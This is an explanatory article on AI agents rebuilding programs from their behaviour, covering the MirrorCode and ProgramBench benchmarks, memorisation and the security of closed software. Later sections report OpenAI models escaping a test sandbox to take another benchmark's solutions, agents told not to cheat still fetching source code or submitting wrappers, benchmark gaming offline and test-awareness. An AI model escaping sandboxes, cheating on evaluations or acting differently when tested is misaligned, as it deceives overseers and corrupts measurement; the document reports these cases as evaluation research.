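# AI reimplementation of software from observed behaviour and its security consequences

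## What it means to rebuild a program from its behaviour

Reimplementation means writing new code that does what an existing program does. People do it to move old software onto new machines, to offer a free version of a commercial product, or because the original code is lost. It used to take skilled programmers a long time, especially when they could not read the original code. AI agents can now do much of this work. An agent is a language model that runs commands, reads the results and continues by itself over many steps.

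In an invented example, a company sells a small tool, `redate`, that converts dates typed in various ways into one standard form. Customers can run it but cannot read its code. An outsider who wants to write an equivalent starts by trying inputs. `03/04/2026` gives "3 April 2026", so the day comes before the month. `31/02/2026` gives the message "invalid date". For two-digit years, `01/01/50` comes out as 2050 and `01/01/90` as 1990, so the tool switches centuries somewhere in between. Six more tries (70, 60, 65, 67, 68, 69) show that the switch falls between 68 and 69. The outsider writes down each finding, and the notes grow into a specification, which describes what the program must do but not how. The outsider then writes a new program from the specification, runs it and the original on the same inputs, and corrects the new one wherever the outputs differ. The original, when used for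 comparison like this, is called the reference program.

The copy may still be wrong. When Britain changed calendars in 1752, 14 September came directly after 2 September. Suppose the programmers of `redate` made the tool reject the eleven dates in between. An outsider who never tries any of those dates will not learn of the rule, and the new program will accept 5 September 1752.

### Source code, binary, documentation and tests

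Programmers write source code, which is text in a programming language, with names for the parts and comments explaining some of their decisions. A compiler translates it into a binary, the machine-readable form in which companies sell most commercial software. According to *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026), names, comments and much of the information about types (whether a stored number stands for a date, a price or a letter) disappear or survive only in part. Loops and conditions become jumps from one instruction to another, and the compiler rearranges code for speed, for instance by copying a short function into every place that uses it. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a review of source recovery by language models, traces the difficulty of recovering source code to the fact that many different source texts can become the same binary.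 Nobody can therefore be certain which one the programmers wrote.

A program's documentation is its manual, help text or readme file. It is meant for users, so it covers the main features and the common ways of using them. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of gomplate, a tool that fills in text templates. Its readme explains the tool's purpose and lists common options. But gomplate also has a large library of built-in functions for mathematics, networking, cryptography and more, and no readme could set out the exact arguments, error conditions and output format of every one.

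A test runs a program on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. The result can include the printed text, any files the program creates, and the exit code, a number that signals success or failure. Chen and colleagues write the score of a rebuilt program as

$$\text{TestRate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{B}(a_i, s_i) = B(a_i, s_i)\right]$$

where $B$ is the reference program, $\hat{B}$ the rebuilt one, and $a_i$ and $s_i$ the options and input text of test number $i$. The bracket counts 1 if the two outputs are identical and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 therefore means that the programs agree on those $N$ inputs, which is less than agreeing on all inputs.

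An agent that has seen every test could write a program that passes them all by looking up stored answers instead of computing them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, therefore includes held-out tests in its *MirrorCode* benchmark. The agent never sees these tests while it works.

### Three starting points

Someone rebuilding a program works from a written specification, a running copy, or the binary. Of these, the specification reveals the least about the program.

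A specification covers only what its writer thought to include. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) prompted a language model to write one for a small coding agent. The 926-word document covered the commands and settings, error handling, and the cycle of running tools and reading their output. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built a working program from it, and that program then built another from the same specification. Both programs satisfy it but may differ on anything it omits. If the manual for `redate` contains only the line "accepts dates as day/month/year", then the century rule, the wording of the error message and the treatment of 1752 are all unspecified. A programmer with only the manual has to guess them and cannot check the guesses.

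Anyone with a running copy can settle any such question by testing it. This is black-box study, which means learning what a program does only from its inputs, outputs and documentation. Studies differ in how much access they allow. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent execute the reference program but not read its file. It calls the program a "comprehensive but opaque oracle" because the program contains all the expected behaviour, but the agent has to query it to discover that behaviour. *SWE-Recreation* (Ding and Xiao, 2026) is stricter. Its agent sees only the pixels on the screen and acts only through pointer and keyboard.

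Good questions aim at what manuals tend to leave out. Chen and colleagues describe four kinds of probing, and all of them apply to `redate`:

- inputs at the edge of what the program accepts, such as an empty line or 29 February;
- deliberate mistakes, to record the exact error message and exit code;
- options in combination, since a manual usually explains them one at a time;
- pairs of nearly identical inputs, to pin down spacing and order in the output.

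Chen and colleagues' agent records its findings under fixed headings, including "Error patterns" and "Edge cases", before anyone writes code. They concede that no outside judge can tell when the specification is finished. The agent normally stops when it judges the work complete, and a limit on steps and hours stops it if it doesn't.

More effort would shrink this gap but could not close it. As *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (2020) points out, a tester knows nothing about a system's behaviour beyond what interaction with it has shown. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026), in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, state the consequence for a Mealy machine, a simple formal model that has a finite number of internal states and, at each input, moves to a state and produces an output. For any finite set of tests and any machine that passes them, one can construct another machine that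 gives the same outputs on those tests and different outputs elsewhere. Tests can guarantee that the guessed machine is right only under an assumption about size, because a set of tests can rule out every rival with at most $k$ more states than the guess. The number of tests needed grows quickly with $k$. In the worst case they must cover every possible sequence of $k$ inputs, so ten possible inputs and six extra states give a million sequences, and real programs accept far more than ten inputs.

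In practice, people and agents assume that programmers write simple rules. The century rule for `redate` covers a hundred two-digit years but rests on eight observations, and nobody checked 23. The assumption is usually right, but it fails in cases like 1752. Graders face the same limit because held-out tests are also finite, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that any test suite covers only part of what the reference program does.

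The binary reveals the most: it contains the 1752 rule, as instructions that compare a date with stored numbers, even if no one has ever typed a date it applies to. Reverse engineering means studying a finished product to learn how it works. It includes both black-box study and opening the binary, which lawyers and engineers sometimes call "white box" work. The main technique for opening a binary is decompilation, which turns it back into something like source code. A conventional decompiler such as Ghidra first translates the bytes into machine instructions and then into an intermediate form that does not depend on the type of processor. It traces how data and control move through the program and writes out code resembling C.

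Conventional decompilers produce code that stays close to the program's behaviour but is unpleasant to read. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) gives the typical examples of `uVar1` in place of a meaningful name and `undefined4` in place of a type. Language models supply sensible names and tidy structure, but Kohli and colleagues warn that they can also produce flawless-looking code that subtly changes what the program does.

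Even the binary leaves some things undetermined. The original names and comments are gone, so a reader can't tell from the file whether the 1752 rule came from a customer's request, a law or a developer's concern for accuracy. Any code that runs on the company's own servers is missing too. The instructions that are in the file are still hard to understand, particularly when the maker has added protections against analysis.

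### Why a reference program suits an AI agent

Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent step by step. The software around the model sends the model a text containing the task. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to run a command, such as `redate 01/01/70`. If the model requests a command, the software runs it, adds the output ("1 January 1970") to the end of the text, and sends the whole text back. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a final answer. The text has a maximum length, so on a long job the software replaces earlier parts with a summary, which can lose details. Details can also be lost when nothing has been summarised. Chen and colleagues describe a run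 in which the agent obtained the full list of gomplate's function groups early on, never referred to six of them again, and left all six out of the finished program. Their remedy is a written specification in a separate file.

A loop can also spend a week working toward the wrong goal. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, an account of an experiment at Anthropic, Carlini writes that the loop helps only if the model can tell how to make progress, and that the check on its work has to be nearly perfect, or the model will solve the wrong problem. Most software work has no such check. The client's wishes are vague and the tests are incomplete, so a person has to judge the result.

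An agent that has a reference program can check its work by running its own version and the original on any input it can think of and comparing the outputs character by character. The comparison is usually quick, needs no person, and can be repeated thousands of times without becoming less reliable. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that AI is easiest to train on tasks where everyone agrees on the right answer and where checks are fast, can run in large numbers and closely reflect how good a solution is. These properties also help an agent in the middle of a job, and checking against a reference program has most of them.

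A reference can also help locate a fault. Carlini's agents were writing a compiler and got stuck on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling it is one giant task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files, picked at random, and the new compiler for the rest. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the new compiler had handled. If it broke, switching more of those files to GCC narrowed the search. This let the agents fix different bugs in different files at the same time.

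In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, Heumann (2026) describes using agents to decompile a video game, at first without giving them a definition of "correct". The agents wrote very readable code that did the wrong things. A reviewing agent accepted deviations from the original because the other agents had justified them in comments. Heumann's solution was an automatic pass-or-fail check for each function.

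The strictest check is the one used in matching decompilation, where the new source code must compile to exactly the same bytes as the original. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* describes agents working unattended for hours to pass that check. A matching binary also removes the problem of untested behaviour, since it contains the same instructions as the original for every input. Comparing outputs is a weaker check, and how exact it can be depends on the outputs. Chen and colleagues use only deterministic command-line programs, which always respond to the same input in the same way. A program that draws pictures, uses random numbers or depends on the time of day is harder to compare.

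### Memorisation

Language models learn from text that includes the source code of many public programs. Memorisation occurs when a model reproduces code from its training data instead of working the problem out. Held-out tests expose a table of stored answers, which fails on new inputs, but they do not catch memorisation, because a memorised copy of the original passes every test.

Researchers have tried several ways to limit the effect of memorisation. Epoch AI screens its target programs for signs that models remember them. Yang and colleagues tried forcing agents to write in a different programming language from the original's, which makes it harder to recite the code from memory. The surest method is to write the reference programs from scratch and keep them private, but this takes a lot of work. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) does this for its benchmark, SRE-Bench.

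Memorisation also matters outside benchmarks. The clean-room method is a traditional defence against claims of copying. One team describes what a program does, and a second team, which has never seen the program's code, writes a new one from the description. A model trained on the original code is poorly suited to the second team's role. This is a greater concern when the original has a copyleft open-source licence, which requires modified versions to be shared on the same terms.

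### The security question

Software makers have long protected their products by selling only the binary and keeping the source code secret. This made it slow and difficult to copy a product, to get past its access controls (technical locks, such as encryption or a signature check, that limit who may use or change software), and to find unpublished flaws. All of this was still possible, but Guadamuz (2026), in *Recreating Adobe*, notes that decompilation could take months or even years, and for most products nobody had both the skill and the patience. AI makes the work faster and easier, and it is unclear how much protection will remain. Defenders benefit too, since, as Shimane and colleagues point out, analysts already depend on decompilers to study malware and look for vulnerabilities when they have no source code. But while a company can sue over a copied product, a newly found flaw can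 be exploited on every affected device until someone repairs it, and some devices are never repaired. AI companies cannot prevent all of this by refusing requests, because anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and run it on their own machine.

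## MirrorCode: rebuilding command-line programs without their source code

MirrorCode is a benchmark that measures how large a program an AI agent can rebuild without seeing its source code. Epoch AI developed it with METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do without human help. METR also gave a grant for the work. The 25 targets are existing command-line programs, in which the user types a command and the program answers in text. They include small Unix utilities, tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression, and interpreters, which run code written in a particular programming language.

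In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Tom Adamczewski, the benchmark's main engineer, says he wanted a kind of task that could be made harder as models improve, because most benchmarks quickly stop being useful. The programs to be rebuilt can range from ten or a hundred lines to tens of millions, as in the Linux kernel. Larger programs don't require longer written specifications, because the original program already determines the correct output.

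### The task and the scoring

The agent starts with the program's documentation, some example tests, and a copy of the program that it can run with any options but not read. It works in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) without internet access, so it cannot look up the original source code or download libraries to do part of the job. The evaluators choose the programming language for the new version.

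The agent has a command line, a text editor, a command that scores its current version on the visible tests, and a command that submits the finished work. Scoring does not end the session, so the agent can get a fairly good measure of its progress at any time.

Each target has hundreds or thousands of tests. According to Epoch AI, they come from the original program's own test suite, from real-world data, and from inputs that a language model helped to write. A test passes only if the new program prints exactly the same text as the original, including any error messages, so one extra space causes a failure. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the agent, and a task counts as solved only if the program passes all of them, seen and unseen. An agent that only stored the answers to the visible tests would therefore pass about two thirds of the total without solving any tasks.

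The 100% rule is harsh on programs with many tests. Suppose a rebuilt program has a 99.9% chance of passing any given test, and suppose the errors are independent. Its chance of passing 2,000 tests in a row is

$$0.999^{2000} \approx 0.135,$$

or about one in seven. Real errors are not independent, since one misunderstood rule can break a dozen tests at once, so this is only a rough guide. But a failed attempt can be very close to a working program. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that models which fail to rebuild a program completely still typically pass 90% or more of its tests.

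Hidden tests do not stop every shortcut. An agent could submit a wrapper that sends each input to the original program and prints its output, which would pass every test. To prevent this, Epoch AI copies the agent's code into a second sandbox that does not contain the original program. It also compares the outputs outside the agent's working environment, so the agent cannot tamper with the comparison. When the developers checked these protections by explicitly telling agents to get a high score by cheating, none succeeded against the current setup.

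That is reassuring about the agents tested, but less so about stronger ones. In *Import AI 466*, Clark (2026) describes how two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and took the solutions to a different benchmark from the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks. A similar escape during a MirrorCode task would be hard to spot from the score, so the scoring depends on the internet ban holding. The targets are open-source programs, and an agent that fetched the original code and translated it would produce a working program that passed the hidden tests in the second sandbox.

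### gotree

Epoch AI's headline result concerns gotree, a toolkit for working with phylogenetic trees, the branching diagrams that show how species or genes descend from common ancestors. It has about 16,000 lines of Go code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, rebuilt it in 14 hours at a cost of $251. The developers believe that a human engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. At forty hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, which would make the agent about 6 to 49 times as fast.

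The cost and the 14 hours were measured, but the human figure is much less certain. While the benchmark was still in preparation, Adamczewski said that its estimates of human time were guesses with no data behind them. The example discussed was the reference implementation of CommonMark, a target of similar size (about 16,000 lines of C) that turns lightly marked-up text into web pages. Adamczewski guessed that it would take a person several weeks, but called this "extremely speculative", according to Epoch AI's transcript.

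Under the benchmark's own rule, Opus 4.7 did not solve gotree, because the best AI-written versions failed one of the 2,001 tests, an edge case in a rarely used command for manipulating date annotations. Epoch AI uses the word "solved" in its main text, but mentions the failure in a note and calls the result near-perfect. The difference would hardly matter to someone who wants a free replacement for a tool like gotree, unless they need that command. Like the 1752 rule in `redate`, the missed case is a detail about dates that few users would run into.

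More than one run has produced this result. According to the June 2026 MirrorCode paper, as quoted by Clark, both Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rebuilt gotree in several programming languages, for $100 to $400. An American software engineer typically costs more than that per day.

Some attempts cost far more. A single run on one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. It was expensive because it ran for so long; at about $137 a day, it cost much less per hour than the gotree run. Epoch AI cites the run to show how much computing the benchmark allows, in contrast to software benchmarks that stop at $1 to $10 per task. It does not present the run as a success. The Decoder reports that no model fully solved any of the largest tasks, so this run presumably fell short of 100% too.

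### From the preliminary results to the leaderboard

In April 2026 Epoch AI and METR published preliminary results under the title *Evidence that AI can already do some weeks-long coding tasks*. On a podcast before the release, Adamczewski said CommonMark was the hardest target that models could definitely complete. Models still failed on the largest targets, such as Apple's configuration language Pkl, after hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), or even a billion. Adamczewski's best guess, with a lot of uncertainty, was that a bigger budget would let models complete these too. Many of the tasks built early in the project to be hard had already become too easy.

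The full paper followed in June. The Decoder reports headline solve rates of 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Epoch AI's June newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), gives the same figure for Opus. The developers estimate that the leading models a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. GPT-5.5 costs three times as much as the older GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Opus 4.7 costs about a third as much as Opus 4.1.

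Clark quotes a more generous count from the paper, in which 17 of the 25 programs (68%) had at least one perfect run and another four had a run above 99%. The 68% is higher than any model's score because it counts the best run by any model in any language. gotree must be one of the four that came close, and the remaining four programs never reached 99%. Models struggled most with ruff, which checks and reformats Python code, and also had particular trouble with a mathematics package and an email authentication library.

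Accounts of the largest programs appear to conflict. The Decoder reports that every model failed on all of them, but Clark quotes the paper as saying that Opus 4.7 "reimplemented pkl", which has 61,000 lines. Most likely, the paper uses "reimplemented" for near-perfect versions, as it does with gotree, and The Decoder counted only perfect ones. Line counts are a poor guide to difficulty. For example, qsv_select, another program on Clark's list, has 87,000 lines but only selects and reorders the columns of a table.

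Epoch AI now keeps a running leaderboard, with settings that differ from the paper's in almost every respect:

| | June paper | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Target programs | all 25 | 15, from the Medium and Large groups |
| Languages for the new version | six, on Small and Medium targets | two per target, generally Go and Ada |
| Token budget per attempt | 1 billion, except on Large targets | 10 billion |
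| Time limit per attempt | none | 7 days |

The leaderboard gives each model three attempts at every combination of program and language. That makes 90 attempts per model, six for each program, and the score is the average share of attempts that pass every test:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{p=1}^{15}\frac{k_p}{6}$$

where $k_p$ is the number of perfect attempts, from 0 to 6, on program $p$.

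In August 2026 Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, reportedly reached 64% on the leaderboard. The developers say that leaderboard scores are not directly comparable with those in the paper, where Opus 4.7 scored 56%. The paper's average includes the small programs, which every model rebuilds reliably. The leaderboard excludes them, which should make its scores lower. Its larger token budget should raise scores, but its time limit should lower them, since it would have ended the 19-day run after a week. If anything, the improvement is probably larger than the eight-point difference, because the leaderboard's set of programs is harder.

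Small differences within the leaderboard don't mean much either, because with only 15 programs, the score depends heavily on which ones are included. If a model solved each program either every time or never, a score of 64% would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.36 / 15}$, or about 12 percentage points. The actual standard error is smaller if the model solves some programs in only some attempts.

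Fable 5 is no longer the newest model. On an Epoch AI index of software engineering ability, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 and GPT-6 Astra scores 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The November issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's general index. Neither index converts into a MirrorCode solve rate, but the August figure is more likely to understate than overstate what the best models can do now.

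### Did the models remember the programs?

The MirrorCode targets are open-source, and Epoch AI accepts that their code was probably in the models' training data. If the models were recalling that code, the results would matter much less for closed commercial programs. The source code of those programs is secret and so not in the training data, and an ability that depended on memory would not carry over to them.

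The developers screened the target programs for signs of memorisation and compared these with the models' results. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results but may have contributed to them.

The successes are stronger evidence than the failures because they suggest that a model can rebuild a program it has not memorized. Famous programs are likely to be both large and well represented in training data, so a model might have memorized much of one and still fail to rebuild it, even if memorization helped. A search for memorized text would also miss cases where a model has retained what a piece of code does but not its wording.

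Results in different programming languages also suggest that the scores don't come from reciting remembered code. Ada is used mainly in fields such as aviation and defence, and there is little public Ada code for models to learn from. Scores that relied on recitation should fall sharply in Ada, but Fable 5 reportedly lost little. The gotree results in several languages are weaker evidence against recitation, because models know most mainstream languages well and can translate between them.

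However, a model can use what it remembers of a program's design in any language, including Ada. It might recall how gotree organises its commands, or which odd cases the program handles. Translation is also getting easier. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, from October 2026, describes stronger performance in languages with little public code, such as COBOL and Fortran, and one of its evaluations is building the database program SQLite from scratch. As models improve at rare languages, a small drop in performance in Ada becomes weaker evidence of where the program came from.

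Epoch AI keeps three of the 25 programs private, and two of them count towards the leaderboard. This prevents anyone from tuning a model to those tasks. Privacy would not help if a model's training data already included the programs' code from another source.

The evidence makes pure recitation unlikely but doesn't rule out partial memorization. Epoch AI expects the ability to carry over to code that models have never seen. That seems reasonable, though unconfirmed, because the agents have to get so many details exactly right and can easily check them against the running program.

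### An unusually precise specification

The developers acknowledge that the conditions are favourable. Every target program prints text, so the benchmark excludes graphical programs, games, and services that depend on many users at once. The agent also gets far more precise instructions than most programmers ever do. In Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski says this precision is part of why agents can keep working on tasks that involve many times more text than a model can hold at once. Greg Burnham, who leads the organisation's benchmarking team, concludes only that good results on MirrorCode show models can develop software from a clear and precise specification, up to a certain complexity.

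*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, which are less well defined than MirrorCode's. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, though the six were among the strongest models available and included the one with the record score on Epoch's general index.

A reader commenting on Epoch AI's June newsletter was harsher, arguing that most of the targets are collections of standard functions with little architecture connecting them, so they break down into the small pieces that language models handle best. The reader also said that the simplest tasks account for much of the 56%. This second point is fair, and the leaderboard now excludes those tasks. The first point applies better to gotree, with its 40-odd commands, than to Pkl, a language whose parts have to work together. It also gives software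 companies little reassurance, because plenty of commercial software consists of many ordinary functions, and a rival who can copy them one at a time still ends up with the product.

Clark goes much further in the opposite direction, suggesting that if agents can rebuild an unfamiliar program from its inputs and outputs alone, they may be able to learn to reproduce other things they interact with, and eventually build an industrial civilisation of their own. MirrorCode is weak evidence for that. Its agents can test the reference program with immediate results, at almost no expense and without risk of damage, whereas experiments in a factory take time and money and can do damage.

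For the security of closed software, the agent should be compared with someone who buys a command-line tool and wants to copy it. Both have the running program and the manual, but the buyer normally lacks the example tests, some of which come from the original developers' test suite. Besides checking the work, those tests show which features matter and which odd inputs the original programmers worried about. The buyer can get correct outputs by running the program, but has to think of the inputs first. This is one reason to expect somewhat worse results on a real closed product than on MirrorCode. Scores are indeed lower on ProgramBench, which hides its tests.

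A perfect score also leaves out much of what a customer would want to know about a copy, because the scorer compares only printed text. A rebuilt program could pass every test and still be slow or impossible for a person to maintain. It could also have security flaws that the original lacks, such as mishandling a file that an attacker has deliberately malformed, and the tests would catch such a flaw only if it changed the output of one of them.

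## ProgramBench: rebuilding 200 programs under hidden tests

ProgramBench is closer than MirrorCode to the situation of someone who buys a program and wants to copy it, because the agent sees no tests. The agent gets the running program, its documentation and any sample files it could not reasonably make itself, such as images. From these it has to write source code and a build script, which contains the commands that turn the code into a working program. Yang and colleagues at Meta, Stanford and Harvard published the benchmark in May 2026. They wanted to measure software design as well as coding, so the agent chooses the programming language and how to divide the program into files and functions.

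The 200 targets are open-source programs, mostly written in Rust, Go, C or C++. The median target has 8,635 lines of code, about half as many as gotree, and sizes range from 212 lines to 2.7 million. The hardest include FFmpeg, which converts audio and video; the database SQLite; and the interpreter for PHP, a language used to build many websites.

### Where the tests come from

Yang and colleagues used an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the tests, because writing hundreds by hand for each of 200 programs would take too long. The agent ran each original program on many inputs and turned what it observed into tests of the printed text, the exit code and any files created. It also reused suitable tests from each program's own project. Unlike the agents that later attempted the tasks, it could read the source code. It tracked which lines its tests had executed and wrote more tests to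 reach the rest. This produced 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program and a maximum of 14,645.

An automatic check flagged weak tests, such as those that checked only whether the program exited normally, and the agent revised them. Yang and colleagues then discarded any test that the original program failed or a dummy program passed. In a sample of 100 projects, the remaining tests executed an average of 79.7% of the lines of code, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. Coverage was lower for some of the largest programs. It was 46.7% for FFmpeg, so a copy could pass every test and still fail to reproduce much of what the untested code does.

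The tests may be unfair because the agent that wrote them could read the source code. Yang and colleagues argue that an agent rebuilding a program can discover any tested behaviour by running the same command on the original. They also checked all 200 targets and found no test that used an undocumented option or subcommand. But the rebuilding agent can only check inputs it thinks to try. With only the manual and a running copy of `redate`, it would have no reason to try the dates affected by something like the 1752 rule, which the test-writing agent could find in the source code.

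### The launch results

Yang and colleagues tested nine models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, giving each up to six hours and 1,000 steps per program. No model fully solved any task. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3.0% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that threshold on 2.5% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%, while the other six models did not reach it on any. Roughly the same programs were hard for all the models, which scored higher on small utilities such as fzf, which searches lists as the user types, than on FFmpeg or PHP.

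The all-tests rule is severe here too. As an illustration, suppose that one copy passes each of 770 tests independently with probability 0.999, and another with probability 0.99. Their chances of passing all 770 are

$$0.999^{770} \approx 0.46 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.99^{770} \approx 0.0004.$$

The first copy has a 46% chance of a perfect score. The second, which gives the right answer 99 times out of 100, has about a 0.04% chance.

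The strict rule only partly explains the zeros. The second copy would fail about eight tests, and the 95% threshold allows 38 failures, so it would almost always pass. If the models had usually produced copies this good, they would have reached 95% on most tasks. The best model did so on only 3%, so most of the copies had substantial gaps.

### Later scores

The zero score lasted about a week before Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's developers, reported that GPT-5.5 had solved a task at two settings for how long the model reasons, once in C and once in Python. According to BestHub's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark*, the program was cmatrix, which fills the screen with falling characters like those in the film *The Matrix*. Each solution took 34 calls to the model and cost $3.17. Opus 4.7 made 178 calls on the same program, at a cost of $10.74, and failed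 19 tests because of two small bugs, one of which made the copy treat colour names as case-sensitive. GPT-5.5 also reached the 95% threshold on 26 of the 200 tasks, or 13%.

By September 2026 the best models were passing most of the tests on average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports mean scores of 87.6% for that model, 86.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 85.4% for Claude Opus 5. A model can average this high and still pass every test for only a few programs. Anthropic removed the six-hour limit for these runs. It also dropped 34 of the 200 programs because the originals passed fewer than 90% of the tests when Anthropic ran them, and on the other 166 it counted only the tests that the original passed. These corrections are sensible, but they probably raise the scores, so the figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

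Anthropic's safeguards also make the Fable scores harder to interpret. Automatic classifiers screen requests for dangerous subjects, including cybersecurity, and can pass flagged requests to another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, includes a chart showing a 100% rate of such fallbacks for Fable 5 on ProgramBench. The classifiers may have mistaken rebuilding a program from its binary for an attempt to attack it. When Anthropic compared single agents with teams on Fable 5.1, the substitute model took over at least once in 72% of runs but handled fewer than 1% of all turns. That seems too little to change the scores much, although Anthropic advises using them to compare set-ups, not as absolute measures.

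In that comparison, a team of five agents reached an average of 60% in half the time a single agent needed, at a higher cost. A lead agent that could create any number of helpers got the highest final score.

### Why ProgramBench and MirrorCode disagreed

In results published within weeks of each other, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of MirrorCode and none of ProgramBench. Both benchmarks require a copy to pass every test, so the scoring rule does not explain the difference. The conditions differed in other ways:

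| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Target programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can see | about two thirds | none |
| Language of the copy | set by the evaluators | chosen by the agent |
| Limit per attempt | 1 billion tokens on most tasks | 6 hours and 1,000 steps |
| What Opus 4.7 spent | $251 on gotree | $3.81 per program on average |

Program size can explain only some of the failures. ProgramBench's largest programs are far bigger than MirrorCode's, but half of the programs in ProgramBench have fewer than 8,635 lines, and Opus 4.7 did not fully solve any of those either.

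The difference in spending probably explains little, because Yang and colleagues found that agents rarely reached the limits. Agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of the 1,800 runs. Almost all the others ran out of time, and one reached the step limit. The $3.81 was what Opus 4.7 used before it stopped. Higher limits alone would therefore have changed few of the results. Sonnet 4.6 also spent seven times as much per program as Opus 4.7 but reached the 95% threshold less often.

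The agents probably stopped early because they had no sign that anything was wrong. A MirrorCode agent can run the visible tests, see that some fail, and keep working, whereas a ProgramBench agent has to invent its own checks and decide when it has done enough. GPT-5.4 typically stopped after 17 commands. Visible tests may account for much of the higher spending on MirrorCode as well as the higher scores. Running one model on the same programs with and without visible tests would help settle this, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

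Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, tested how much a model's ProgramBench score depends on the software that runs it. GPT-5.5 passed an average of 58.0% of the tests in OpenAI's Codex, 63.7% with a simple controller that handed out work to other agents, and 71.5% with a more elaborate controller. The elaborate controller repeatedly reviewed progress, listed possible next steps, weighed them against the remaining budget, and chose what each agent would see. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 1.7 points higher with it than in Claude Code. Across the paper's benchmarks, the elaborate controller generally kept improving as the budget grew, while the simple one levelled off. ProgramBench's launch runs used a deliberately minimal agent program, so they may have understated what some of the models could do.

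Faulty tests also explain some of the zeros. If the original program fails one of its own tests, a faithful copy will fail it too and cannot get a perfect score. Yang and colleagues had removed the tests that the originals failed on their machines, but Anthropic later found many more failures, which it attributes to tests whose results vary between runs. Faulty tests do less to explain why so few copies reached 95%, because a copy can fail a few bad tests and still reach that score. Another group, Vetto, has since built a replacement called *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 new tasks with extra controls against duplicated tests, unfair tests and opportunities to cheat.

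### Forcing a different language

Since all 200 programs are public, memorisation could affect these scores too. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment but required each copy to use a different language from the original. If the scores had come mainly from memorised code, they should have fallen for every model. They fell noticeably for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models, and hardly changed for the rest.

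The result is hard to interpret because the rule also changed which languages the models used. In the main experiment, agents had chosen a different language from the original in half of the runs. Under the new rule, the share of copies written in Python rose from 36% to 51%. Yang and colleagues suggest that models are poor judges of which language suits them, so the rule may have pushed some of them towards a better one. The two Opus models may have done worse because they could rely less on memory or because they switched to a less suitable language.

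Vetto doubts that exposure to the code helps as much as one might expect. It draws an analogy with the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that starts from B. A model that has read a program's source code may likewise be unable to recover that code from the program's behaviour. The launch results fit this view, since no model could reproduce SQLite or FFmpeg even though the source code of both is widely available.

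### Looking up the source code

Yang and colleagues also gave four models unrestricted internet access but explicitly told them not to cheat. Nine AI judges then read the record of each run and checked whether the model had found the original source code or submitted a wrapper around the original program. A majority of the judges flagged 36% of the runs by Sonnet 4.6, 21% of those by Opus 4.6, 20% of those by Gemini 3 Flash, and 1% of those by GPT-5 mini, the weakest model. Looking up source code accounted for at least 79% of the flagged runs.

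These rates are uncertain because the judges disagreed on 40 to 57% of the tasks for the three stronger models. It can be unclear whether an agent is doing permitted research or cheating, for example when it reads a forum post that quotes a few lines of the program's code. Yang and colleagues concluded that they could not rely on detecting cheating and kept the internet blocked for the main experiment.

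Snorkel AI (2026) notes that the ProgramBench team later described agents gaming the benchmark even without internet access. Snorkel AI saw related behaviour on its own coding benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench. In 49% of trials, Fable 5 showed signs of knowing that it was being tested. These signs tended to appear when an agent was looking for an existing solution instead of working one out.

An agent copying a closed commercial product usually can't find the source code, so the results without internet access are the better guide to that case. The cheating rates matter more to anyone commissioning an independent rewrite of an open-source program. Telling the agent not to look at the original is weak protection, and a later review of its records may not show whether it did.

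### The structure of the copies

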